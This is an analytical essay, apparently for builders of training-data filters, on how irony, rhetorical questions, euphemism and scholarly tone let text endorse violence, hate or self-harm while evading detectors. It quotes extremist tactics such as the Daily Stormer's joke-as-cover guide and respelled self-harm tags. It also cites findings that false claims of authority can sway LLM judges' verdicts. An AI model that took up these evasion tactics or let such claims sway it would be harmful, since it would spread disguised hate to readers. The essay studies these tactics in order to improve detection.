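An author can also use irony, rhetorical questions or jokes to approve of harm in ordinary words, without secret meanings or altered spellings. Each gives the author a different way to deny the approval afterwards.

An ironic author says one thing and relies on the reader to understand another. On the Turkish forum Ekşi Sözlük, users post short entries under a shared title, and one title described Syrians as invading a beach. A user wrote beneath it that the Syrians were "our brothers", tired out by war, and asked whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) classify the entry as sarcastic hate because the sympathy is a pretence. If anyone objected, the user could claim the sympathy was sincere.

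A rhetorical question implies a statement, but its writer can claim to have only asked a question. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) interprets such questions by turning them into the statements they imply. In a tweet from *ParsHate*, the author asks Iran's clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", which presupposes that they will hang. No word in the question is hateful, and a model trained on the dataset labelled the tweet harmless.

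The form of a question seldom shows whether it is rhetorical. In *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025) cite an estimate that only about 15% of rhetorical questions are easy to tell from real ones. "Why not?" means yes in reply to an invitation to coffee, but is a request for a reason in reply to "Don't take the usual route". "Who will miss the Vellish?" could likewise express contempt for them or open an obituary.

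An author can approve of harm openly and then withdraw the approval by calling it a joke. KPBS's *How Extremists Weaponize Irony To Spread Hate* (2021), an NPR report, describes an episode of the far-right broadcaster Nick Fuentes's show. A viewer asked how to "punish" his wife, and Fuentes told him to hit her, went on like this for minutes, and then said he was kidding. A lexical scorer might well flag a transcript of this because the violence is explicit, but a more sophisticated judge could mistakenly accept the excuse.

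### Satire and irony that serves harm

Writers can also use irony to condemn harm. Under another Ekşi Sözlük title, about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, a user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do. Metin and Keküllüoğlu label this entry sarcastic but not hateful. Unlike the beach entry, which makes fun of the Syrians, it makes fun of the question. Their annotators had to work out what the writer of a sarcastic entry meant before deciding whether it was hostile to a group. Annotators looking for endorsement of harm would similarly need to decide whether a joke mocks the victims or the people who approve of what happened to them.

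The wording of a sentence may not show whether it is ironic or sincere. Suppose a fire in the Vellish quarter kills eleven people, and the next morning two people post the same sentence: "Good news for light sleepers: the riverside has never been quieter." One is a satirist mocking neighbours who used to complain about the noise and now seem untroubled by the deaths, while the other is glad that the Vellish are gone. A reader can tell the two posts apart only by using evidence from outside the sentence.

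| Outside evidence | Satirist | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | A satirical magazine that has mocked the mayor for calling the fire an accident | A blog that calls the fire "the clearance" |
| Author's other texts | An article demanding that the police arrest the mob | An appeal for money to pay the mob's lawyers |
| Audience replies | Vellish readers thank the author | Readers ask which street is next |

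The author's other texts are probably the best guide to whether a post is sincere, since someone who raises money for the mob is unlikely to be mocking its supporters. Replies are weaker evidence. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (Sinokki, 2025), a philosophical study of extremist humour, cites research showing that people's enjoyment of a joke depends partly on how they feel about other groups. Someone who hated the Vellish might enjoy the satirist's post because of that hatred.

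Outside evidence eventually settled a real dispute of this kind. The historian Elaine Frantz told NPR that editors who supported the early Ku Klux Klan joked about its attacks "in order to be deniable". In the early 1870s a Georgia congressman testified that the Klan did not exist, and that mischievous boys sometimes dressed up to scare black people. According to Frantz, newspapers and government investigations then published so much testimony from black witnesses that nobody could plausibly deny the killings.

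### The Daily Stormer style guide

Outsiders rarely have written proof that a publisher uses jokes as cover. An exception is the 17-page style guide of the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi site, which leaked in 2017. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* reports that the site's system administrator had shared the guide in a chat channel to recruit writers, offering $14.88 per article, a figure that combines two white supremacist codes.

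The guide, which Sinokki attributes to the site's founder, Andrew Anglin, calls for a light tone because most people dislike sincere, raging hatred. It adds that "the unindoctrinated should not be able to tell if we are joking or not." Anglin admits that the irony is "obviously a ploy" and that he really does want to gas Jews. He compares humour to the cherry flavour in children's medicine, and says the aim is to dehumanise the site's enemies until "people are ready to laugh at their deaths". In a passage quoted by Salon (2017), he expects curiosity or "naughty humor" to attract readers and repetition to persuade them. He later said in an interview quoted in SPLC's *Andrew Anglin* that the site was "mainly designed to target children".

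Two pieces of Anglin's advice would cause trouble for filters. He told writers to quote mainstream news articles at length so that the site would gain some of their credibility. Much of the text on such a page is therefore ordinary newspaper prose, which could raise the page's quality score and lower its toxicity score. According to May and Feldman's *Understanding the Alt-Right*, he also wanted writers to mock the stereotype of the hateful racist, and regarded this as self-deprecating humour. A labeller therefore can't assume that someone who sounds like a parody of a racist is a satirist.

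The Daily Stormer is fairly easy to filter. Its writers used slurs freely, so a word blocklist would catch many of its pages, and an address blocklist could remove the whole site. Posts written in the same tone on an ordinary blog, but without the slurs, would be much harder to catch.

### How well detectors handle sarcasm and rhetorical questions

Metin and Keküllüoğlu measured how sarcasm affects hate speech detection, using 479 Ekşi Sözlük entries about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees. They counted a rhetorical question as sarcasm when the writer meant something other than the literal question. The table compares three of the models they tested. They trained BERTurk, a small Turkish language model, on an existing hate speech dataset, and gave the two large models only instructions. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

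| Model | Plain hate missed | Sarcastic hate missed | Harmless plain entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 21% | 63% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 18% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 24% | 42% | 60% |

BERTurk missed hate three times as often when it was sarcastic. The large models caught most of the sarcastic hate but flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often because they misclassified political criticism as hate. As with GPT-5-mini, this false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary web pages. Neither large model is among the best available now.

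Recognising sarcasm may not be the main difficulty for large models. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on roughly 97% to 99% of all the posts, so they can't have misread many of the sarcastic ones. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run locally, agreed on only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts. The posts were unusually clear, because Haman kept only those that three leading models had labelled identically. They also contained no hate, so the models did not have to decide whether the sarcasm was an attack on a group.

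People find that second decision hard too. When *ParsHate*'s annotators disagreed about sarcastic or figurative tweets, it was over whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical.

Smaller models seem to benefit from training on sarcasm. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a model based on BERT to detect sarcasm before training it on hate speech. Its recall on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, improved by 9.7%.

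Language models have trouble recognizing rhetorical questions even when no hate is involved. Ikumariegbe and colleagues collected 971 questions from Reddit with endings such as "Why not?" and "So?", which can be rhetorical or genuine depending on the context. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested without extra training, mistook 27% of the rhetorical questions for genuine ones, and GPT-4.1 mistook 45%. GPT-4o generally did better when given more of the surrounding discussion. Training it on some of the questions also helped, but it still misread almost a quarter of the rhetorical ones, including some that expressed disbelief or sarcasm.

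Part of the explanation may be that language models have no single internal signal for rhetorical questions. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two large models. Probes trained on Twitter questions detected rhetorical questions on Reddit with an AUC of about 70% to 80%, and vice versa. But when probes trained on the two datasets ranked the same questions, the top-ranked questions often overlapped by less than a fifth. Some probes responded to a stance developed over a long argument, and others to the phrasing of the question. A filter trained on one kind of rhetorical question could therefore miss much of the other kind.

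### What a crawled page leaves out

Crawled pages often lack the evidence needed to interpret an ironic text. Without its title, the entry about taxi drivers reads as a complaint about traffic, and the one about the beach reads as a plea for refugees.

Context can be lost at several stages of preparing training data. Programs that extract text from web pages discard images and try to discard menus and sidebars, which may contain the notice that a site is satirical. C4 deletes lines without final punctuation, so it will remove the word "Satire" if that survives extraction as a line above the article. Deduplication may remove a disclaimer that appears at the foot of every page. Replies may be on a later page that the crawler never copied.

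Images can matter as much as words. Sinokki describes a Daily Stormer article praising a passenger who had to leave a flight after a racist tirade. A text corpus would omit the picture of Hitler giving a speech that directly follows the praise. HuffPost's article on the style guide reproduced most of the guide's passages as images, so a text-only copy keeps the reporter's scornful comments but loses most of the passages that provoked them.

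Missing context can also make harmless text look hateful. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes an experiment in which Menini and colleagues had people relabel a set of posts when they could see the surrounding conversation. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. But when Menini and colleagues gave the conversations to a classifier, it performed worse, so models may not use extra context effectively.

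Brook and Markov tried to replace some of the missing context by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write a background note for each tweet in Latent Hatred. With the notes, a small classifier's F1 on hateful tweets rose from 0.65 to 0.69. A language model can explain who a politician is or what a phrase refers to, but it can't recover a remark that the crawler didn't copy.

A developer who has kept the page addresses could also give an LLM judge several pages from the same site along with the doubtful one. That should work well for a personal blog but less well for a large forum, where the other pages mostly show what other people think.

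### The argument that nobody means it

Someone could object that ironic endorsement is harmless because it is insincere. Gavin McInnes, founder of the far-right Proud Boys, told NPR that its members were "funny dudes, not Nazis". Many people who share shocking jokes online probably don't want anyone to get hurt.

Some authors do mean what they say, though, and have explained why they pretend to be joking. Anglin's admission is one example. Fuentes also said in a 2020 video that irony gives "cover and plausible deniability for our views", and mentioned Holocaust denial as a subject where irony is needed.

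A joke can also affect readers whatever its author believes. Sinokki argues that a joke combines two conflicting ways of seeing something, and that in an extremist joke one of them is the ideology. To find the joke funny, readers have to see its subject through that ideology for a moment. They needn't accept it, but they have practised using it, and they are less likely to examine it critically because they are enjoying themselves. This account of how such humour could persuade people is plausible, but Sinokki did not test it experimentally.

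Other evidence of how these jokes affect readers is limited. Anglin claimed in the guide that people who find an exaggeration ridiculous are "still affected by it on an emotional level", but he had an obvious interest in believing that his method worked. NPR reports that a student in Los Angeles who supported Fuentes and posted racist memes answered a complaint by calling his posts "post irony". Prosecutors later charged him with storming the US Capitol in January 2021. His case is a reason to distrust that excuse, but it can't show that jokes changed his views.

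Research on rhetorical questions gives mixed results. According to *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), they make a message more persuasive when its arguments are strong and the topic matters little to the reader, but less persuasive when the arguments are weak.

The objection has a more basic problem when applied to training data, because a corpus does not record whether a writer was sincere. The satirist and the sympathiser wrote the same sentence about light sleepers, so a model trained on either post alone would be trained on identical text. The sympathiser's post would be no safer if he had secretly been joking, and the satirist's good intentions make no difference unless the surrounding text shows them, as it would if her sentence appeared on the same page as her article demanding arrests.

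## Euphemism in communities that praise violence or self-harm

A softer word, such as "clearance" for the burning of the Vellish quarter, can change people's judgement even when they know the facts. Psychologists have studied why, and their findings help explain the language of groups that praise violence or self-harm.

### How a softer word changes moral judgement

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people who do harm usually keep their ordinary moral standards and find ways not to apply them. He calls this moral disengagement, and one form of it is euphemistic labelling. Soldiers say they "waste" people rather than kill them, and pilots on bombing missions say they are "servicing the target". Other speakers borrow the jargon of respectable work. Members of the Nixon administration, for example, called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan".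 A speaker can also leave out the person responsible. Bandura quotes a driver who told the police that a telephone pole "was approaching" when it struck his car.

Leaving out the person who acted affects blame. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on framing and describe an experiment about a woman who accidentally started a restaurant fire. Participants blamed her more, and held her liable for more of the cost, when they read that she "flopped the napkin" than when they read that "the napkin flopped".

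In Bandura's account, euphemism is most powerful when combined with a moral justification and a flattering comparison, because together they replace guilt with pride. It matters to anyone labelling text whether a euphemism only makes harm sound milder or also presents it as good. "Collateral damage" makes civilian deaths sound milder, but reporters use the phrase without approving of the deaths. "Cleansing" can also present killing as an improvement, and only this second kind of euphemism is good evidence of endorsement.

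Bandura cites a 1975 experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when the researchers described aggressive acts in sanitised terms. Most of his other evidence on euphemism is examples, which can't show that the words caused anything. Later experiments tested how euphemism affects people who read about an act.

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies of 1,906 US residents, which Kara-Yakoubian (2021) describes in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*. In the first two, participants read statements such as "Emily working at a meat processing plant" or "Emily working at a slaughterhouse", then rated how far they agreed with the action and whether the statement was true, deceptive or a lie. They judged the actions more favourably when the wording was more agreeable, but considered both kinds of wording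 largely honest. In the third, participants rated speakers who used either kind as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. In the fourth, giving some participants factual details of the event reduced the effect of the wording but didn't eliminate it.

*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) found a similar pattern in studies of bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Euphemisms made the offences seem less severe and reduced participants' desire to punish them. When the researchers had participants turn the euphemisms back into plain terms, the effect shrank but again did not disappear.

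Euphemism seems to have a modest effect on how wrong people judge an act to be. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, asked 38 people to rate wrongdoing in 40 short scenarios on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.09 with a plain word and 3.61 with a euphemism, so readers still thought the euphemistic versions described serious wrongs. Some of the gap may be reasonable. One scenario pairs "lie" with "conceal", and a person can conceal something without lying. Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of positive and negative framing in moral reasoning, a broader category than euphemism. It found an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias.

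Leaving out a harsh word may soften readers' reactions as much as a euphemism does. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes five experiments in which people reacted more negatively to the same practices when they were called "torture" than when they were called "enhanced interrogation". The last experiment, with 1,223 participants, added "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation", and both softened reactions about as much as "enhanced interrogation". People were apparently reacting to the word "torture". Such words also raise a page's score on lexical scorers, so an author who leaves them out makes readers more lenient and lowers the score.

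These experiments used invented events and unknown speakers, whereas members of a community know who is talking and often already agree with them. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) comes closer to that situation. American partisans rated speakers who used their own side's terms for a political event as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described it neutrally. Opponents rated the same speakers as untrustworthy and immoral. If extremist groups work the same way, members gain standing by using the group's terms, even when no one needs persuading.

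### How extremists honour attackers

Bandura observes that one group's terrorism is another group's liberation movement, "fought by heroic fighters". Attackers come to see a killing as selfless martyrdom by comparing it with cruelties inflicted on people they identify with. Supporters can use the same vocabulary afterwards, as in the table, where it describes the man who lit the first torch in the Vellish quarter.

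| The killing becomes | Example | What the reader has to take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Somebody had to step forward, and he did." | The town needed the fire |
| Defence | "Our children sleep safely because of him." | The Vellish were a danger to children |
| Cleansing | "The river runs clean again." | The Vellish were dirt |
| Martyrdom | "He gave up his freedom for us." | His prison sentence was a sacrifice for a good cause |

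None of the examples mentions a fire, a death or the Vellish, and each relies on presupposition.

The language of defence also reverses the roles of attacker and victim. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which participants read a report about an alleged sexual assault. When the report presented the accused man as the real victim, participants supported him more and his accuser less.

Members of a group that honours attackers can praise a killing by posting the killer's name on its anniversary. American prosecutors who charged two leaders of a white supremacist network in 2024 said that it honoured attackers as "saints". Suppose a man called Corin Renn killed several people, including Ilse Vorr. "Remember Corin Renn tonight, nine years on" is praise for a killer, while "Remember Ilse Vorr tonight, nine years on" is mourning for a victim. A scorer would need to know who the two people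 were to tell the posts apart. Searching for attackers' names would not be enough, because court reports and histories contain the same names. Searching for "martyr" would have the same problem, since most pages that use the word are probably about religion or history.

Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 covers statements that glorify terrorism, including by "any form of praise or celebration", but only if members of the public could reasonably infer that they should imitate the conduct. Like the American decisions on threats, the Act considers how a reasonable audience would understand a statement. Its test is too narrow for labelling a corpus, because a post can present a massacre as admirable without suggesting that anyone repeat it.

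### Eating disorders and suicide

Pro-eating-disorder communities present an illness as a way of life. Members may describe it as discipline or control, which makes the harm sound like an achievement and treatment sound like failure. Some write about the illness as a friend, so that recovery seems disloyal. Pro-suicide writing presents death as peace, partly by leaving out the people who would grieve and the fact that most suicidal crises pass.

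Bandura was writing about harm to other people, so his theory may not fully explain euphemisms for self-harm. The people who use them are often ill and may be looking for company more than trying to persuade anyone. A label should therefore describe what the text presents as good, without blaming the writer.

### Instagram's tag bans

In 2012, after these communities received press coverage, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced plans to limit the spread of the communities' posts. Instagram blocked searches for some tags and put warnings on others. In a 2016 paper, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the results using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had respelled the restricted tags, and the spellings grew more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the groups that used the new spellings.

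Posts under the respelled tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The title adds that the bans made things worse, but this comparison can't establish that. More seriously ill people may have been more willing to follow the community to a new tag, in which case the bans separated them from the others without making anyone more ill. The study is better evidence that the bans failed to stop the posts.

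Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed up with a study of more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings kept growing more common. Newcomers adopted the most heavily altered ones, and those who did tended to stay active longer. The spellings may have begun as a way around moderation, but they seem to have also become a sign of membership, which would give people a reason to use them even where no filter applies.

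Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to organisations that offer help, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Both ideas work only while a person is searching, so neither helps a developer filter stored pages. A developer who restored the original spellings still could not tell from them whether a page encourages people to stay ill or describes getting better.

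### Recovery writing with the same vocabulary

Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder might write, "It felt like a friend, and it was the only thing I could control. It took me two years to see how much that friend was hurting me." A pro-harm post could contain the first sentence word for word and then urge readers to stay loyal to the friend. Both posts use "friend" and "control", and the recovery account may well use more clinical terms, so a lexical scorer could rate it as more harmful.

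The recovered writer reports the euphemism as something she used to believe and explains what was wrong with it, while the pro-harm writer still relies on it. The past tense does not reliably separate the two, because a person can also look back on an illness with longing. A safer test is whether the text would still serve its purpose if its author did not approve of the harm. The recovery account would still do so, but the appeal to stay loyal would make no sense.

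The same question helps with writing about suicide. A father who writes that his daughter "is at peace now" is comforting himself and his family. He could add that he would give anything to have her back, and the sentence would still comfort them. A writer who recommends death to readers because it brings peace could not sincerely add that they should stay alive.

"Uncertain" is the right label for some pages, as it was for the burglary statistic. A person in the middle of an illness, for example, may describe its appeal in one paragraph and wish to be free of it in the next.

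Splitting a page into pieces makes recovery memoirs and similar texts harder to judge, because a memoir may spend a chapter reproducing the author's old way of thinking before rejecting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* tested Perspective API on whole web pages by cutting each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score. Under that method, a single quoted passage could get a recovery memoir removed.

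### Automated euphemism detection

Early systems looked for substitute words. Zhu and colleagues published an influential one in 2021, *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. It starts with plain terms for a forbidden subject, such as names of weapons, and works in four steps:

1. Find sentences that contain the plain terms, and blank those terms out.
2. Discard sentences that could be about almost anything.
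3. Have BERT predict which words would fit the remaining blanks, and list the words it ranks highly across many sentences as possible euphemisms.
4. Use a second classifier to work out what each euphemism stands for.

In a sentence such as "he pulled a ___ on the cashier", Zhu and colleagues' system might fill the blank with "heater", an old slang word for a gun. They reported detection accuracy 30% to 400% higher than that of earlier methods. But they tested the system on drugs, weapons and sex, where a euphemism usually stands for a thing. The system would not show whether a writer approves of that thing, and it has no obvious way to detect praise spread over a whole sentence, as in "Our children sleep safely because of him."

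Another approach might be to look for words that seem out of place. Gorodnicheva and colleagues measured this for their scenarios with a small Russian language model, using surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the preceding text)

A word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The plain words averaged 9.67 bits, the euphemisms 10.34 and the neutral words 10.75, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 40 scenarios, the test could have missed a small difference, but the results provide no evidence that a filter could use surprisal to find euphemisms.

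More recent systems judge the whole page. *Towards Safer Pretraining* gave GPT-4o a prompt that separates "topical" pages, such as clinical guidelines and recovery programmes, from "toxic" ones, such as pro-anorexia communities and romanticised suicide. On 491 expert-labelled pages covering five kinds of harm, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages with a precision of 87%, while Perspective found 51% with a precision of 80%.

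The prompt was less precise on self-harm, where it found 83% of the toxic pages with a precision of 59%. The test set had only 12 toxic self-harm pages, so these percentages correspond to about 10 correct flags and 7 mistaken ones, and a few more pages could change them considerably. On hate and violence, which would include praise for attackers, the prompt found 61% of the toxic pages with a precision of 73%. The researchers attribute many of those errors to pages that only report a hateful or violent incident.

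GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better, but the prompt didn't transfer well between models from the same period. It found 55% of the toxic pages with Gemini 2 Flash and 3% with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, so a developer would need to retest it after every change of model.

Because a large model takes too much computing to run on a whole corpus, the researchers also trained a small one, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, HarmFormer's precision and recall on self-harm were both 88%. GPT-4o's own precision was far lower, but it was measured against human labels, so the two figures can't be compared directly. HarmFormer's score shows how closely its labels match GPT-4o's, including on any pages where GPT-4o mislabelled recovery writing as encouragement.

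## Endorsement of harm in scholarly and business prose

Some authors endorse harm in the formal prose of a journal article or a management guide. This formal style makes their text more likely to pass both toxicity classifiers and quality filters.

A toxicity classifier learns about harm mainly from online comments, where people who want to hurt someone usually insult them. Hardly any of those comments resemble scholarly or business prose, so the classifier has little chance to learn that a calm, well-edited paragraph can be harmful. A quality filter learns from encyclopedias, books and news, so it gives the same paragraph a high score for its style.

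Authors can benefit from this without trying to fool anyone. In *Very Fine People*, Hemphill compared about 275,000 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront and 756,000 tweets from an "alt-right" network with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. The white supremacists swore less than the Reddit users, and they wrote in much the same way on their own forum as on Twitter. Their restraint therefore can't be only an attempt to get past moderators, although Hemphill thinks it also helps them avoid detection and look respectable. Part of the difference in swearing may come from using Reddit as the comparison.

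Hemphill concludes that platforms let "decorous but defamatory speech" stand and recommends that they give profanity less weight when detecting toxicity. In the VentureBeat article *To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022), she adds that automated systems miss most white supremacist speech when they associate hate with vulgar language.

A developer could instead train a classifier to detect one ideology. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) describes one for people who wanted finer distinctions than "hate speech" or "abusive language". Its developers warn that it may still flag harmless posts that mention marginalised groups, and that most of its data dates from 2015 to 2019.

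### What quality filters prefer

The best-known study of which texts a quality filter selects is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). The researchers rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 in 2020 from its published description. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier gives each text a probability of being "high quality".

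They then scored articles from American high school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Each doubling of length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" took away 5.

Suppose a Vellish survivor writes a 400-token first-person account of the fire, and a scholar who approves of the fire writes a detached 1,600-token essay. The essay is two doublings longer, which gives it an 18-point advantage, and the survivor's pronouns widen the gap to 23 points. This is only a tendency, since all the features the researchers measured explained about a third of the variation in scores.

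The filter did not favour accurate reporting. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in the scores. With samples that large, any real difference must be small. The scores are probably similar because both kinds of outlet write in a newspaper style.

They also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language examination with the filter. Essays answering a question about advertising scored 67 points higher than those answering the baseline question, while a high mark from the examiners added only about 3 points. The filter's scores evidently depended far more on the topic and the style it encouraged than on how well the candidate wrote.

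Newer filters can make a similar mistake. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers fluent pages containing deliberate errors. Most of its text reads like technical documentation. The researchers checked 158 of the text pages by hand and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 70% of them. DCLM's quality classifier would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

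That result shows that a trained classifier can score reference-like prose higher than ordinary pages even when the content is wrong. It comes from corrupted text, so it doesn't measure how often endorsements of harm pass. The complete DCLM pipeline kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text. But across the pipelines tested, most removals came from a rule that drops pages in which too many words contain no letters. That rule removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate, and an ordinary essay would pass it.

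### Advocacy written as scholarship

Pseudo-scholarly advocacy uses the form of research to support a conclusion that its author won't give up. Undark's *Draper’s Millions* describes one example, the journal The Mankind Quarterly. Its far-right founders wanted to block racial integration in the United States, end immigration from everywhere except Western Europe and promote eugenics. According to Undark, they used academia "as cover" to present this programme to politicians as scientific fact. They published race science openly, and the journal's front cover showed three heads labelled as types of human.

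Scholarly defences of coercion have a long history. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed in a medical report that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named "drapetomania", and recommended whipping to prevent it.

Other authors present the denial of an atrocity as a revision of the historical record. The best-documented case is David Irving, who sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. In 2000 a British judge ruled against him, finding that he had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence and that his errors all tended to exonerate Hitler.

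Not all such writing endorses harm in the sense used here. Cartwright clearly does, because he prescribes the whipping. An author who claims that a group has inherited low intelligence, or that a massacre never happened, makes a false or prejudiced claim but may not present any harm as good or deserved. The page endorses harm if the author uses the claim to justify how people have treated the group or should treat it. If the author does not, labellers can record the claim separately, as they can with a stereotype.

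### A scholarly paragraph and three kinds of filter

Suppose a historian who approves of the riverside fire publishes this paragraph:

> Recent scholarship has begun to revise the received account of the riverside fire. Parish registers record four burials that month, against the eleven deaths claimed by Vellish organisations. Surveys also place Vellish self-control below the national mean in every generation since records began (Table 3). The fire is best understood as the correction of a settlement policy that had failed both communities.

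A lexical scorer would find "fire", "burials", "deaths" and the name of a group. These words are common in news and history, and the paragraph contains no insult or threat, so the score would probably be low. The group's name might raise the score more than anything the historian says about the group.

A quality filter like GPT-3's would probably give the paragraph a high score because it is impersonal, fluent and about policy, and refers to a table. The filter can't check whether the table exists or whether the registers are complete. If the Vellish bury their dead outside the parish, the count of four proves nothing, but a reader can't tell from the page whether they do.

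An LLM judge could detect that "correction" presents the killings as a remedy, and that the earlier sentences make the remedy seem smaller and more reasonable. Whether it labels the paragraph as harmful depends partly on its guidelines. *Towards Safer Pretraining* includes academic studies of societal biases and objective analysis of conspiracy theories in its harmless "topical" category. That exemption is necessary, but the judge has to distinguish academic pages from pages that only look academic.

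This seems to be difficult. The GPT-4o prompt in that study found 87% of the toxic sexual pages but only 57% of the toxic pages classified as ideological harm, which includes pseudoscience, health disinformation and political radicalisation. There were only 50 of these ideological pages, and the prompt missed about 21. A current model might do better.

Claims of authority can still sway current models. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, by challenging their verdicts on difficult items. When the models classified ToxiGen statements as toxic or benign, a counterargument changed 14% of their verdicts on average, and a false claim that independent reviewers disagreed changed 25%. Across the datasets that had correct answers, changed verdicts moved away from the right label far more often than towards it. The researchers challenged the models in conversation,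 so their results don't establish that false authority within a page has the same effect. But the historian's appeal to "recent scholarship" is the same type of claim, and developers should test whether such appeals change their models' verdicts.

### Extremist sources in C4 and Grokipedia

In 2023 the Washington Post analysed which sites supplied the text of C4, the corpus filtered with Shutterstock's word list. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Stormfront was among them, ranked 27,505th. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, which would be about 60,000 in a corpus of 156 billion. According to The Root's *Here’s How AI is Feeding Your Friends Racist Propaganda*, the Post classed VDARE, an anti-immigration site, as news.

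These shares are tiny, and a ranking of sites can't show what any page argues. But the remaining Stormfront pages must have contained none of the listed words, which fits Hemphill's finding that the forum's users swear relatively little.

Extremist claims can also enter a corpus indirectly, when a more respectable-looking page repeats them. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses the Grok language model to write its articles and choose their sources. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited Stormfront 42 times, VDARE 107 times and unz.com 227 times, while Wikipedia cited each site at most once. The paper lists unz.com among anti-immigration, antisemitic or anti-Muslim sites.

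The figures in Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* imply about 43 million citations in total, so those three sites account for fewer than one in 100,000. Sources that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted were more widespread, appearing in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's, and in 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics.

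An article about Stormfront may have good reason to quote it, but Triedman and Mantzarlis object that Grokipedia cites such sites without commenting on their reliability. Its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about the deaths of people who knew the Clintons, cites the conspiracy site InfoWars and describes its lists of deaths as "drawing on public records and witness accounts". This description gives a fringe claim the tone of an encyclopedia, though it doesn't endorse harm. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia would probably score Grokipedia's version of the claim higher than the original.

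Academic citations on a page don't guarantee that its other sources are reliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, compared with two for Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert seem to contradict them in *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). In an October 2026 revision, they classified nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and found that Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic and news sources, and more on user-generated content and think tanks. Both studies can be right, because the first counted the most-cited websites across all articles and the second classified individual citations in heavily edited ones. The studies were also almost a year apart, so Grokipedia may have changed.

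References may also fail to support the text. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found Grokipedia entries nearly identical to Wikipedia's except for wrong or missing references. Readers can suggest corrections, but DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing them (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

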